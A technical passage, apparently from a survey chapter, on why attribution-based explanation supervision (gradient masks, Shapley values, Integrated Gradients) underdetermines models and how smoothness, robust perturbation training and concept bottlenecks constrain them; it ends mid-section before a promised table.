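A confident model could nearly satisfy a mask on the gradient of $p_1$ while relying only on the shortcut. Lerma and Lucas generally favor probabilities, but because of these vanishing gradients they suggest that methods such as Grad-CAM may do better with raw scores. Using raw scores for supervision would again let a model satisfy the mask by shifting its scores. Ross and colleagues' 2017 penalty uses the sum of log-probabilities, so a shift can't satisfy it, but it has a blind spot at $p = 0.5$. A penalty on the gradient of the score difference can't be satisfied by a shift and has no blind spot. With more than two classes, constraining the difference between each class and one reference class covers all the pairs.

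Constraining the gradients of score differences still does not determine $c$ in the quadratic family $f_c$. If $z_1 - z_2 = f_c(x)$, the gradient of this difference on the data is $(1, 0)$ for every $c$. At the off-data input $(1, 0)$, the probability of class 1 is 0.73 with $c = 0$ but 0.27 with $c = -2$, so the two models predict different classes.

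## What Shapley values and Integrated Gradients leave undetermined

Very different models can have the same Shapley values or Integrated Gradients, because each method averages many measurements of the model into one score per feature. This holds even though both methods compare the input with a baseline and so, unlike a gradient, depend on the model's behavior far from the input.

The models $x_1 + x_2$ and $2x_1x_2$ both output 2 at the input $(1, 1)$ and 0 at the baseline $(0, 0)$. Shapley values average how much each feature adds when it is switched from its baseline value to its input value, over both orders of switching. In the sum, each feature always adds 1. In the product, the first feature switched adds nothing and the second adds 2, so each feature's average is also 1. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores, because the product's slope in each feature rises steadily from 0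 to 2 along the line from the baseline to the input and averages 1, which is the sum's slope everywhere. Both methods therefore give both models the scores $(1, 1)$, even though setting $x_2$ to 0 makes the sum output 1 and the product output 0.

The input gradient does distinguish this pair, since it is $(1, 1)$ for the sum and $(2, 2)$ for the product.

The scores are even less informative when a model multiplies more features together. The model $x_1x_2x_3$ outputs 6 at $(1, 2, 3)$, and with a baseline of zero, both methods give each feature a score of 2. Yet raising $x_1$ by 1 adds 6 to the output, while raising $x_3$ by 1 adds only 2. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes models like this, where each of $d$ features receives exactly $1/d$ of the output regardless of its value.

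### Counting what Shapley values miss

With $p$ features there are $2^p$ subsets, and the model has an output $v(S)$ for each. If we measure these outputs relative to the baseline, the empty subset always has output 0, which leaves $2^p - 1$ free numbers. The Shapley values are $p$ independent weighted sums of them. The changes to the outputs that leave every Shapley value the same therefore form a space of dimension

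$$2^p - 1 - p.$$

For n features and a fixed baseline output, the Shapley values at one input leave 2^n − n − 1 degrees of freedom in the values assigned to feature subsets. This is 1 for two features, 4 for three and 1,013 for ten. A label at the same input doesn't reduce this number because, by completeness, the Shapley values and the baseline output already determine the model's output there.

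Game theorists call this space the *null space* or *kernel* of the Shapley value. Two games have the same Shapley values exactly when their difference lies in this space, a characterization given in *Equivalent N-Person Games and the Null Space of the Shapley Value* (Kleinberg and Weiss, 1985). *Veto players, the kernel of the Shapley value and its characterization* (Béal, Rémila and Solal, 2014) gives a simple recipe for everything in it. The recipe is to choose a group of two or more features and lower the output by the same amount for every subset that contains all but one of the group. When features are added one at a time, the group's next-to-last member then contributes less than before, and its last member contributes more by the same amount. In a random order, each member is equally likely to be in either position, so the two effects cancel. Features outside the group contribute what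 they did before.

There are $2^p - 1 - p$ such groups, and Béal and colleagues prove that combining their changes produces every difference that leaves Shapley values unchanged. With two features there is only one group, and its change turns the sum into the product by lowering the outputs at $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ by 1.

Averaging the same contributions with different weights recovers little of the missing information. A *semivalue* is any average of a feature's contributions whose weights depend only on how many features are already present. The Shapley value is one example, and the Banzhaf value, which weights all subsets equally, is another. Fried (2026), in *What Semivalues Cannot See*, restates the known result that all semivalues together supply only $p^2 - p + 1$ independent numbers. For ten features that is 91 out of 1,023. With four or more features, some differences don't affect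 any semivalue. One of Fried's examples corresponds to the model

$$(x_1 - x_4)(x_2 - x_3)$$

at the input $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ with a baseline of zero. Every semivalue is zero, and so are Integrated Gradients and the input gradient. The model nevertheless returns 1 at $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ and $-1$ at $(1, 0, 1, 0)$.

Scores for groups of features recover more. By Fried's formula, scores for single features and pairs supply at most 336 of the 1,023 numbers for ten features, and recovering all of them requires scores for groups of up to five. These counts may exaggerate the problem, because they give equal weight to functions that would never arise in practice. On Fried's measure of how much of a game semivalues can detect, classical applications such as dividing airport landing fees score between 0.90 and 1.00, while a random game scores 0.089. Trained networks could score anywhere in between.

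*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to measure what Shapley values leave out. A feature's *residual* reflects how much its contribution depends on which other features are present. All the residuals are zero exactly when the contributions add up. The paper intends residuals as a warning to people who read explanations, but a supervisor could also use them as training targets. Shapley targets together with residuals of zero would determine the output for every subset at that input, because each output would be the baseline output plus the scores of the features present. This would take a lot of computation, since ten features give 5,120 pairs of subsets that differ by one feature. Requiring zero residuals would also forbid interactions that the task may need.

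Integrated Gradients leaves even more undetermined at a single input. It depends only on the model's gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input, so the model's outputs elsewhere can change freely as long as those gradients stay the same.

### Any score with any local behavior

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a stronger result about what one can infer from a score. Suppose someone sees the score of feature $j$ at an input $x$ and wants to know how the output responds when that feature moves by up to $\delta$, for example whether the output changes at all. Let $g$ be any possible response over that range.

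The result covers attribution methods that are complete and *linear*. Linear here means that in an additive model, a feature's score is the score its own curve would receive alone. Integrated Gradients and the interventional version of SHAP have both properties. There are two further assumptions:

- The feature can take values beyond the range of interest, and the baseline distribution $\mu$ puts some probability on those values.
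- The model class includes functions that follow $g$ within the range and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this when $g$ is itself piecewise linear.

Under these assumptions, their Theorem 3.4 states that for every response $g$ and every number $\phi$, the class contains a model $f$ with

$$\Phi_j(f, \mu, x) = \phi \quad\text{and}\quad f(x') = g(x'_j) \text{ whenever } |x'_j - x_j| \le \delta,$$

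where $\Phi_j$ is the score of feature $j$. In words, any local behavior can go with any score.

The proof uses a model that depends on feature $j$ alone. By completeness, its score is

$$\phi = g(x_j) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X_j)].$$

The first term of the difference depends on the model's behavior at the input, while the average depends partly on its behavior far from the input. One can therefore keep $g$ as it is and change the function elsewhere until the average gives the desired score.

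For instance, let the input be 1, the baseline 0 and $\delta = 0.2$. Define $f(t) = t$ for $t \ge 0.8$ and $f(t) = 1 - t/4$ for $t < 0.8$. The output is 1 at both the input and the baseline, so the score is 0, although the slope at the input is 1. Conversely, a function that equals 1 for $t \ge 0.8$ and falls linearly to $-4$ at the baseline has a score of 5, although small changes to the input do not change the output.

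Theorem 3.3 turns this into a statement about statistical tests. A test looks at the score and decides whether to reject the hypothesis that the model's response is $g^{(0)}$ in favor of $g^{(1)}$. Its *specificity* is the lowest probability, over all models with response $g^{(0)}$, that it correctly keeps the hypothesis. Its *sensitivity* is the lowest probability, over all models with response $g^{(1)}$, that it correctly rejects it. For every such test,

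$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

No test can do better than a coin flip that ignores the model, because the class contains two models with the same score but different responses, and the test has to treat them alike.

### Zero scores as training targets

Theorem 3.4 includes the case $\phi = 0$, so a model can meet a target of zero attribution at an input and still respond strongly to the masked feature there. But the models in the proof don't have to fit any labels, so one might expect the training data to rule them out.

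The two-feature example shows that labels need not do so. Suppose the supervisor wants a Shapley value of zero for the shortcut $x_2$, and consider

$$h(x) = x_1 + x_1x_2(x_2 - x_1).$$

The extra term is zero when the features are equal and when either is zero. Fitting the labels and computing Shapley values with a zero baseline involve only such inputs. The model therefore fits every label and has Shapley values $(t, 0)$ at every data input $(t, t)$, just as the model $x_1$ does. But its gradient at $(1, 1)$ is $(0, 1)$, so around that point it responds to small changes in the shortcut but not to small changes in the core feature.

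Integrated Gradients would rule out this model, because it gives $x_2$ a score of $1/3$ at $(1, 1)$. If $x_2$ scores zero at every data input, the slope in $x_2$ must be zero all along the data line, because the path from the baseline stays on that line. However, the quadratic family $x_1 + c(x_1 - x_2)^2$ still satisfies the zero-score constraint for every $c$ under both Integrated Gradients and Shapley values.

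Kumar and colleagues describe an admissions model whose discrimination a zero SHAP value would hide. The model computes gender + department − 2 × gender × department and admits applicants with a positive total. Gender is $-1$ for men and 1 for everyone else, and the two departments are 1 and $-1$. If both features average zero and are independent, the SHAP value of gender is zero for every applicant to department 1, because gender's own effect and its interaction with department cancel. Yet in that department men have a total of 2 and everyone else has a total of 0, so the model admits all the men and rejects everyone else.

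A feature can have a SHAP value of zero at every possible data input even though the model's output clearly varies with that feature. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, constructed an example with ring-shaped data. SHAP evaluates the model at inputs that combine feature values from different data points. Many of these inputs lie off the ring, where the model can take whatever values make the feature's SHAP values zero on the ring.

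They propose checking the scores at the mixtures as well. They define the *extended support* as all combinations of values that the features take individually, and prove that a feature's SHAP value is zero throughout this set exactly when the output doesn't depend on the feature anywhere in it. Shuffling each column of the data table separately produces samples from this set. In the two-feature example, it could produce $(1, 2)$, where $x_2$ has a Shapley value of 1 under the model $h$.

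Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove that if a feature's average score on shuffled data is small, the feature has little effect on that data. The guarantee applies to the output of Kernel SHAP even when it approximates the true SHAP values poorly. They intended the result for feature selection, but a supervisor could also apply a mask to shuffled inputs, without needing labels for them. This suits tables better than images, because shuffling each pixel separately turns photographs into noise. The mask must also be right for every input.

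### Tests on ordinary networks

Models built for a proof might be rare in practice. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks from different random seeds on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For each network, they computed attributions at 20 test inputs and used them to predict how the output would change when one feature moved by up to 10% of its range.

The experiments used two tasks. The *recourse* task, named after advice to people who want a different decision, was to predict whether raising a feature would give a higher output than lowering it, based on whether the feature's score exceeded a threshold. The *spurious-feature* task was to predict from the size of the score whether changing the feature would change the output by an unusually large amount. The correct answers came from running the network on altered copies of each input.

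SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Three local methods (plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME) sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images. Integrated Gradients generally did worse with an all-zeros baseline than with one that set each feature to its minimum.

The image results are weaker evidence about explanation supervision than the tabular ones, because the tests treated single pixels as features, while masks usually cover whole regions. The failures arose in networks that were not trained to match target explanations. Penalizing the scores could make the failures worse, because any change that lowers a score would reduce the penalty.

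Restricting models to a small class does not necessarily avoid the problem. Bilodeau and colleagues consider models of the form $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. Under a condition on the baseline, the score and the slope have opposite signs for more than a quarter of these models. For example, the slope of $x^2 - x$ at 1 is 1, so raising $x$ raises the output, but the score is $-0.75$ when the baseline distribution has mean 0 and variance 0.75.

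### Where the impossibility stops

The theorems describe the worst case over a rich class of models. They do not imply that a typical trained network has misleading scores, and they do not apply to linear models, which the scores can identify. They also apply only to the scores at a single input. Complete attributions at every input determine the function, and in an additive model targets at relatively few inputs are enough. For SHAP, the proof covers only the interventional version. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional version but have not proved it.

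A plain gradient is also enough to answer some local questions. In Proposition 3.5, the task is to distinguish models whose output changes by at most $\delta\varepsilon/2$ when a feature moves by up to $\delta$ from models whose output changes by more than $\delta\varepsilon$. If $\delta$ is small enough, the gradient always gives the right answer, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients can still do no better than guessing because their scores depend on the distant baseline. A gradient mask at an annotated input therefore guarantees that the output is nearly flat in the masked feature very close to that input, which a zero SHAP score there does not guarantee.

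The distance $\delta$ in the proof depends on the model. For any fixed $\delta$, the function $(2\varepsilon/\delta)x^2$ has a slope of zero at $x = 0$ but changes by $2\delta\varepsilon$ when $x$ reaches $\delta$. A single distance that works for a whole class of models therefore requires a limit on their curvature.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead running the model on many altered inputs and looking at the outputs directly. This works if the model's slope has a known limit. Suppose that limit is 1, and the question is whether changing ten watermark pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs would have over a 90% chance of detecting such a change and would never raise a false alarm. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. The same limit on slope does not solve the problem for SHAP or Integrated Gradients,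 because the counterexamples can satisfy it.

Later work extends these results to other model classes and to rankings of features instead of scores. Günther and colleagues prove that a SHAP explanation at one input is uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, no ranking can be faithful, complete and stable across equally good models.

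## Pinning the model down with smoothness and robustness assumptions

An explanation target at one input restricts a flexible model only at that input. To restrict the model at nearby inputs too, the supervisor has to assume something about how it behaves there. The supervisor can, for example, assume that the model's slopes change slowly, or require the model to stay insensitive to the masked features throughout a stated region.

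Every member of the quadratic family $f_c(x) = x_1 + c(x_1 - x_2)^2$ matches the labels and target gradients on the data line $x_1 = x_2$, so we can use this family to see what each assumption achieves.

### Limits on the free number

Suppose the second derivative in $x_2$ never exceeds $L$ in absolute value. For $f_c$ this derivative is $2c$, so

$$|c| \le \frac{L}{2}.$$

Moving $x_2$ away from the data by $\delta$, with $x_1$ held fixed, changes the output by $c\delta^2$, which is at most $L\delta^2/2$ in size. The same limit holds outside the quadratic family for any function with zero slope in $x_2$ at an annotated input, because its slope at distance $r$ is at most $Lr$ in size, and integrating that bound from 0 to $\delta$ gives $L\delta^2/2$. With $L = 0.2$, the output at the off-data input $(1, 0)$ must lie between 0.9 and 1.1. With $L = 2$, it can lie anywhere from 0, the shortcut's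 output, to 2.

A curvature bound also rules out the small ReLU network that uses the core feature near the data and switches to the shortcut at a distance of 0.1, because its slope in $x_2$ jumps from 0 to 1. Under a bound of $L$, the slope needs a distance of at least $1/L$ to rise from 0 to 1.

A supervisor could go further and choose the smoothest function that fits. *Some results of the Lipschitz constant of 1-Field on $\mathbb{R}^n$* (2014) gives explicit formulas for the extreme functions that match given outputs and gradients while the gradient changes as slowly as possible. In the two-feature example, the target gradient is $(1, 0)$ at every data point, so the smoothest fit has a constant gradient, and $x_1$ is the only function left.

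Now drop the curvature bound and require the slope in $x_2$ to be at most $s$ wherever $x_2$ is within $\kappa$ of its annotated value. At distance $\kappa$ the slope of $f_c$ has size $2|c|\kappa$, so

$$|c| \le \frac{s}{2\kappa}.$$

With $s = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, $c$ lies between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. This limits the output everywhere, but only because the family has a single unknown. For a general function, the requirement guarantees only that shifting $x_2$ by $\delta \le \kappa$ changes the output by at most $s\delta$. The switching ReLU network meets this requirement with $s = 0$ and $\kappa = 0.1$.

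### Weight decay as a hidden assumption

The 2017 loss does not bound curvature explicitly, but its weight decay term limits curvature indirectly. A single hidden unit $v\,\sigma(ux)$ has second derivative $vu^2\sigma''(ux)$, so halving both weights cuts the largest possible curvature to an eighth. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) prove more generally that the sizes of the layers' weights bound the combined size of all the second derivatives in a fully connected network with a smooth activation. A similar bound holds for ReLU networks. They recommended weight decay to stop small disturbances of an input from changing its explanation.

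Heo and colleagues argue that gradient penalties need this smoothing in order to work. They analyze a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions that one updates with data. Its *length scale* sets how far an input has to move before the function can change much. They add the information that the slope in $x_2$ is zero at every training input, and they draw the inverse squared length scale from a Gamma distribution with mean $\alpha/\beta$. Their Theorem 1 states that

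$$f(x_1, x_2 + \delta) - f(x_1, x_2) \ge \frac{2\delta\alpha}{\beta}\,\Theta\big(x_1^2x_2^6 + \delta x_1^2x_2^5\big),$$

where $\Theta$ denotes a quantity of the same order as the expression in parentheses. The supervisor can reduce the right-hand side only by lowering $\alpha/\beta$, which makes the function smoother in both features.

As stated, the theorem can't hold for all data. If every label is zero, the fitted function is zero everywhere and doesn't change. The proof also relies on approximations, so the result is better read as a description of how sensitivity scales with smoothness than as a strict bound.

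In their toy example, the decision boundary stayed curved under the gradient penalty alone, but strong weight decay straightened it, as the argument predicts. For two-layer ReLU networks with zero masked gradients at the training inputs, they also derive a bound on how much the output changes when the masked features move. The bound grows with the distance moved times the sum of the squared weights, which weight decay penalizes.

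*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) provides more direct evidence. They trained networks on digits with decoy patches and reduced the share of images that had masks, while keeping weight decay at its tuned value. Accuracy on the worst digit class hardly changed for any method that used weight decay, including the 2017 penalty. Accuracy fell quickly when they moved weight decay away from its tuned value. They suggest that in many earlier experiments weight decay may have controlled reliance on the shortcut more than the masks did, or was at least necessary.

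The choice of optimizer settings can also impose smoothness. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, prove under idealized conditions that stochastic gradient descent with a larger learning rate settles, on average, on functions with lower curvature with respect to the inputs. In their experiments, using an explicit curvature penalty took about four times as long as using a larger learning rate. Two teams with the same masks and loss could therefore impose different smoothness assumptions by choosing different learning rates.

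### Training on perturbed features

Heo and colleagues propose changing the masked features during training and requiring the right answer each time. With $m$ equal to 1 for masked features and 0 for the others, their loss for one example is

$$\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \gamma \max_{|\epsilon_d| \le \kappa}\, \ell\big(f(x + m \odot \epsilon),\, y\big).$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, so the perturbation changes only the masked features, each by at most $\kappa$. The weight $\gamma$ sets how much the perturbed examples count. This loss restricts the model's outputs, whereas a gradient penalty restricts its slopes. In the quadratic family, moving $x_2$ by $\kappa$ shifts the output by $c\kappa^2$, so if training keeps the shift below $e$, then $|c| \le e/\kappa^2$.

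Theorem 2 gives the corresponding result for the Gaussian process:

$$|f(x_1, x_2 + \delta) - f(x_1, x_2)| \le 2C\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\delta_{\max} f_{\max}.$$

Here $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest distance in $x_2$ between a possible input and its nearest training input, and $f_{\max}$ is the largest output. The new quantity is the *coverage* $C$, the largest distance in $x_2$ from any possible input to one where training has achieved a low loss. The bound still includes the smoothness term $\alpha/\beta$, but the supervisor can now shrink it by lowering $C$ and leave the function free to curve. Lowering $C$ requires wide perturbations. For example, if $x_2$ can range from 0 to 1, the training data are at 0.5 and $\kappa$ is 0.2, $C$ may still be 0.3.

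Finding the worst perturbation exactly is impractical for a neural network, so Heo and colleagues test three substitutes:

- The **average** version adds random noise to the masked features and averages the loss over several draws.
- The **adversarial** version searches for a bad perturbation. It takes seven gradient steps that raise the loss and pulls the result back within $\kappa$ whenever it strays outside. The search can miss the worst case.
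- The **interval** version replaces each masked feature with the range from $x_d - \kappa$ to $x_d + \kappa$ and computes a range for every unit, layer by layer. It then trains on the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible scores for the others. If the network still classifies the example correctly, it does so for every perturbation in the region.

The interval ranges can be much too wide. Suppose two hidden units both compute $x_2$ and the output is their difference. The output is always zero, but the calculation treats the units separately and returns a range from $-2\kappa$ to $2\kappa$. This excess width grows with depth, and Heo and colleagues recommend the interval version only for networks with fewer than about four layers.

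The experiments tested the methods on leaf and skin-lesion photographs and on a harder decoy dataset, in which an image that reveals the label fills half of each picture, beside the digit. The table gives accuracy on the worst group of test images, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | Digits with decoys | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
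| 2017 gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Average | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Adversarial | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Interval | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| Adversarial and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
| Interval and gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

The differences on skin lesions are small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 7.4 points for the gradient penalty. On the decoy digits, combining perturbations with the gradient penalty was nearly twice as accurate as using either alone.

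### Many irrelevant features

Heo and colleagues explain the weak results on decoy digits with a linear example. Suppose $D$ irrelevant features all equal the label $y$, and one relevant feature equals $y$ plus noise of variance $1/K$. The average version adds independent noise of variance 1 to each irrelevant feature. By their Proposition 1, the fitted model gives each irrelevant feature a weight of $1/(D + K)$ and the relevant feature a weight of $K/(D + K)$. With $K = 10$:

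| Irrelevant features | Weight on the relevant feature | Total weight on the irrelevant ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model can average the irrelevant features, which largely cancels the added noise. With 100 of them, the average has a noise variance of only 0.01, compared with 0.1 for the relevant feature. Stronger perturbations would help, but their variance has to grow in proportion to the number of irrelevant features. Raising the variance from 1 to 100 brings the total weight on the irrelevant features in the 100-feature case back down to 0.09.

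Heo and colleagues present this as a drawback of perturbation methods, but the 2017 penalty shares it. For a linear model with squared error, adding noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the masked features raises the expected loss by $\sigma^2\sum_d w_d^2$, which is a penalty on the squared masked gradient. Spreading a total weight of 1 evenly over 100 features, instead of putting it all on one, reduces that sum from 1 to 0.01. A true worst-case perturbation would be harder to evade, because it would move all the features in the same direction and their effects would not cancel, but it is difficult to find in a network.

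### Penalizing the worst gradient in a region

Ghitu and colleagues keep the gradient penalty but apply it to the worst point in a region around each annotated input. They call the method R4, for "robustly right for the right reasons". Its penalty is

$$\lambda \max_{\lVert\xi\rVert \le \kappa} \big\lVert m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m \odot \xi)\big\rVert.$$

In the quadratic family, the 2017 penalty is zero for every $c$, while this penalty grows with $|c|\kappa$ and is zero only when $c = 0$.

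If the masked gradient is no larger than $s$ throughout the region, the mean value theorem implies that moving the masked features within it changes the output by at most $s\kappa$. Ghitu and colleagues derive a looser limit, $s\kappa(1 + \kappa/2)$, from the claim that a bound on the gradient also bounds the second derivatives. That claim is false in general. For example, the function $0.001\sin(1000x)$ has a slope of at most 1 but a second derivative of up to 1,000. The guarantee still holds because the mean value theorem argument doesn't use the claim.

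They approximate the maximum by sampling random perturbations, by an adversarial search, or by interval calculations through both the forward and backward passes. Sampling and searching can underestimate the worst gradient, and intervals overestimate it. As written, the paper's formulas for these approximations measure how far the gradient moves from its value at the annotated input, not how large it is. A model that outputs $x_2$ has the same gradient everywhere, so these formulas would not penalize it. Training must therefore also penalize the gradient at the annotated input.

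The experiments covered six datasets. Three had artificial shortcuts: decoy patches on digits, decoy patches on skin images, and a telltale name at the start of each movie review. The baselines included the 2017 penalty, the same penalty on gradients averaged over noisy inputs, and Heo and colleagues' interval training. This table again gives worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Labels alone | 2017 penalty | Interval training and penalty | R4, sampled | R4, adversarial | R4, interval |
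|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with patches | 22.4% | 85.4% | 88.1% | 88.9% | 89.5% | 94.7% |
| Skin images with patches | 48.4% | 68.3% | 70.1% | 69.5% | 70.5% | 78.1% |
| Reviews with names | 0.1% | 64.7% | not run | 74.0% | 83.0% | not run |
| Skin lesions | 51.7% | 63.0% | 70.9% | 78.2% | 66.7% | 71.5% |
| Plant leaves | 52.5% | 64.8% | 76.0% | 66.5% | 79.2% | 82.3% |

Some version of R4 came first on every row, but not always the same one, and a practitioner would have to choose a version before seeing the test results. The sampled version was best on skin lesions but worse than interval training on plant leaves, where its accuracy had a standard deviation of 29 points. The case for R4 over interval training rests on these experiments, because the theoretical argument that Ghitu and colleagues also offer relies on a loose bound. For a linear model with $k$ masked features, they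 bound the masked weights under interval training by a quantity that grows with $\sqrt{k}$. The $\sqrt{k}$ factor is unnecessary, since limiting the output change over the whole region already limits the length of the masked weight vector, whatever the value of $k$.

Ghitu and colleagues report that R4 can work with masks on only 20% of the training examples. On the digits with patches, R4's interval version kept its accuracy as they removed masks and collapsed only when none were left. It used no weight decay, so the masks must have made the difference. Accuracy fell much faster for the 2017 penalty and interval training, but in that comparison they also reduced weight decay as they removed masks, so weaker smoothing may explain some of the fall. The digits are also a favorable case, because the patch looks similar across images and a few masks can work as well as many.

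The quality of the masks mattered more than their number. Enlarging masks until they covered core features did the most damage, while shrinking them had little effect.

### Cost and scale

Heo and colleagues found that training on skin lesions took 2.3 times as long with the gradient penalty as with labels alone, 2.2 times as long with interval training and 4.9 times as long with adversarial training. Adding the gradient penalty to interval and adversarial training raised their figures to 3.5 and 7.0. In R4, interval calculations take up to four times the computation of an ordinary forward and backward pass, and each step of the adversarial search needs a gradient of a gradient.

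Interval methods need little compute for the guarantee they give, but they don't scale well. The accuracy of R4's interval version dropped quickly when Ghitu and colleagues changed the number of layers. For the image network ResNet-18 and the language model BERT, they used only sampling and adversarial search, which give no guarantee about untested perturbations.

### What smoothing does to core features

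Weight decay smooths a network's response to every feature. Suppose the correct rule is $x_1^2$, whose second derivative is 2. A bound of 0.2 on all second derivatives would keep $c$ within 0.1 of zero, but it would also exclude the correct rule. Limiting curvature only in $x_2$ would avoid this, but as Heo and colleagues point out, a deep network has no separate smoothness setting for each input feature.

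The gradient penalty can cause the same damage, because the easiest way to shrink the masked gradients may be to shrink all of them. On the decoy digits, the typical masked gradient was 0.0023 with the penalty and 6.7 with interval training, but relative to the gradient on the digit itself, it was 0.26 with the penalty and 0.05 with interval training. The penalty had made the network insensitive to nearly everything, which helps explain why the two methods worked so well together. On ordinary photographs with masked backgrounds, the penalty lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 88.3%, while adversarial training combined with the penalty kept it at 94.6%.

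Ghitu and colleagues measured the same effect by computing how widely the gradient could range as features vary. On skin lesions, the 2017 penalty reduced this range from over 0.4 with labels alone to about 0.002 for both masked and core features, and average accuracy fell from 82.0% to 72.5%. On the digits with patches, R4's interval version was far more selective, with a range of 0.9 for masked features and 39 for core features, compared with 4.4 and 7.7 for the 2017 penalty.

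### When the perturbations miss the shortcut

Robust training protects against the changes it covers, but a shortcut may change in other ways once the model is in use. The simplest failure is a region that is too small. On the decoy digits, adversarial training without a gradient penalty reached 13.6% worst-class accuracy with $\kappa = 0.1$, hardly better than training on labels alone, and 51.4% with $\kappa = 3$. A region that is too large can make training harder, and accuracy fell to 42.6% with $\kappa = 5$.

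Removing an object is a bigger change than adding noise to it. Heo and colleagues took benign skin images that contained colored patches and painted over the patches with average skin color. Accuracy on these images dropped from 99.0% to 62.2% after adversarial training and from 98.5% to 81.6% after interval training. The results varied by about 17 points between runs, but the networks were clearly still using the patches. In a similar test, they added noise to the background of leaf photographs. With the weakest noise, the gradient penalty and its combination with adversarial training had nearly equal worst-group accuracy, at 66.1% and 67.2%. With the strongest noise, their accuracy fell to 34.8% and 50.8%.

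Some shortcuts don't fit inside a mask. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* compared penalties on attributions with training on copies of each image that showed only the object. Training on the copies raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points, three times the best gain from the penalties. It helped most when the shortcut was a corner patch or a background that strongly predicted the label. It helped less when each class had its own color cast over the whole picture, because removing the background leaves the cast on the object. Widening $\kappa$ would not solve this, since the perturbations never reach the object's pixels. The hospital cues in chest X-rays pose the same problem because they are present in most regions of the image.

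### Consistent attributions under transformations

A supervisor without masks may still know that certain changes to an input should not affect its label. Flipping a photograph of a dog, for example, does not change the label, and the evidence for that label should move with the image. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns this expectation into a training target that needs no annotations.

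Their method divides an image into 16 regions and adds them one at a time, choosing at each step the region that best supports the model's prediction. It stops when the chosen regions alone give the predicted class a score of 0.7. The method then flips or otherwise transforms the image, and the loss requires the corresponding region to be the best choice at each step of the same sequence. The loss uses only images that the model classifies correctly and confidently from a compact set of regions.

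On a 100-class image dataset, the overlap between the regions chosen before and after a flip rose from 0.14 to 0.27, and accuracy fell from 93.6% to 93.3%. The effect on predictions was smaller, with average accuracy across cropped, rotated, warped and rescaled images rising by 0.55 points for one convolutional network and 0.33 for another. The second network did slightly worse on crops and rotations. An epoch took 5.4 hours, compared with 2.6 for ordinary training.

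Jiao and colleagues warn that two matching attribution maps need not come from the same decision process, so they build their targets from the model's outputs on parts of the image and avoid gradients. But even a perfectly faithful map would not determine whether the model relies on the core feature or a shortcut, because the targets come from the evidence the model already uses. If a skin lesion has a ruler beside it, flipping the image flips both, so a model that relies on the ruler in every view still satisfies the consistency constraint, which only excludes models that use different evidence in different views.

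## Pinning the model down through concepts and internal structure

A supervisor can also restrict how a model computes its output. Additive models, which can't combine features, are one example. *Concept bottleneck models* are more flexible. One network turns the input into a list of named concepts, such as "red light" and "pedestrian", and a second function computes the output from those concepts alone. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, write this structure as

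$$x \xrightarrow{\ \phi\ } c \xrightarrow{\ \psi\ } y.$$

Training then uses two losses, one for the output $y$ and one that penalizes differences between the concepts $c$ and annotators' labels. The concepts are the explanation, and the model's structure guarantees that the output depends on the input only through them.

Concept labels are expensive, so researchers in *neuro-symbolic AI*, which combines neural networks with logical rules, often do without them. They supply the rule $\psi$ and train on output labels alone, hoping the rule will give each concept its intended meaning, but often it doesn't.

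### Two concepts and a known rule

Suppose each image shows two bits, $A$ and $B$, and the label is $y = A \text{ XOR } B$, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 otherwise. The model applies this rule exactly, so the network only has to learn to read the bits. Every label is still right if the network swaps the two bits, or if it reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, because neither mistake changes whether the bits differ.

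Marconato, Morettin and colleagues call such solutions *reasoning shortcuts* in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025). A reasoning shortcut is a wrong assignment of concepts, unlike the shortcuts discussed so far, which are input features. We can count reasoning shortcuts by treating the network as a map from the true bits to the bits it predicts. The pairs $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ both give label 0, so the network can predict either pair for each of them. The same holds for $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, which both give label 1. With two options for each of four pairs, $2^4 = 16$ maps fit all the labels, and 15 of them are reasoning shortcuts.

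More generally, let $S_y$ be the set of concept combinations that lead to label $y$. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, show that when the data include every combination, the number of maps that fit the labels is

$$\prod_y |S_y|^{|S_y|}.$$

They also count what remains after two remedies. The first adds a *reconstruction* loss, which requires a second network to rebuild the input from the concepts. This prevents two different combinations from receiving the same concepts, so each factor drops to $|S_y|!$. The second supplies concept labels for some combinations. A third remedy restricts the network to reading each bit separately. The counts for two-bit XOR are as follows.

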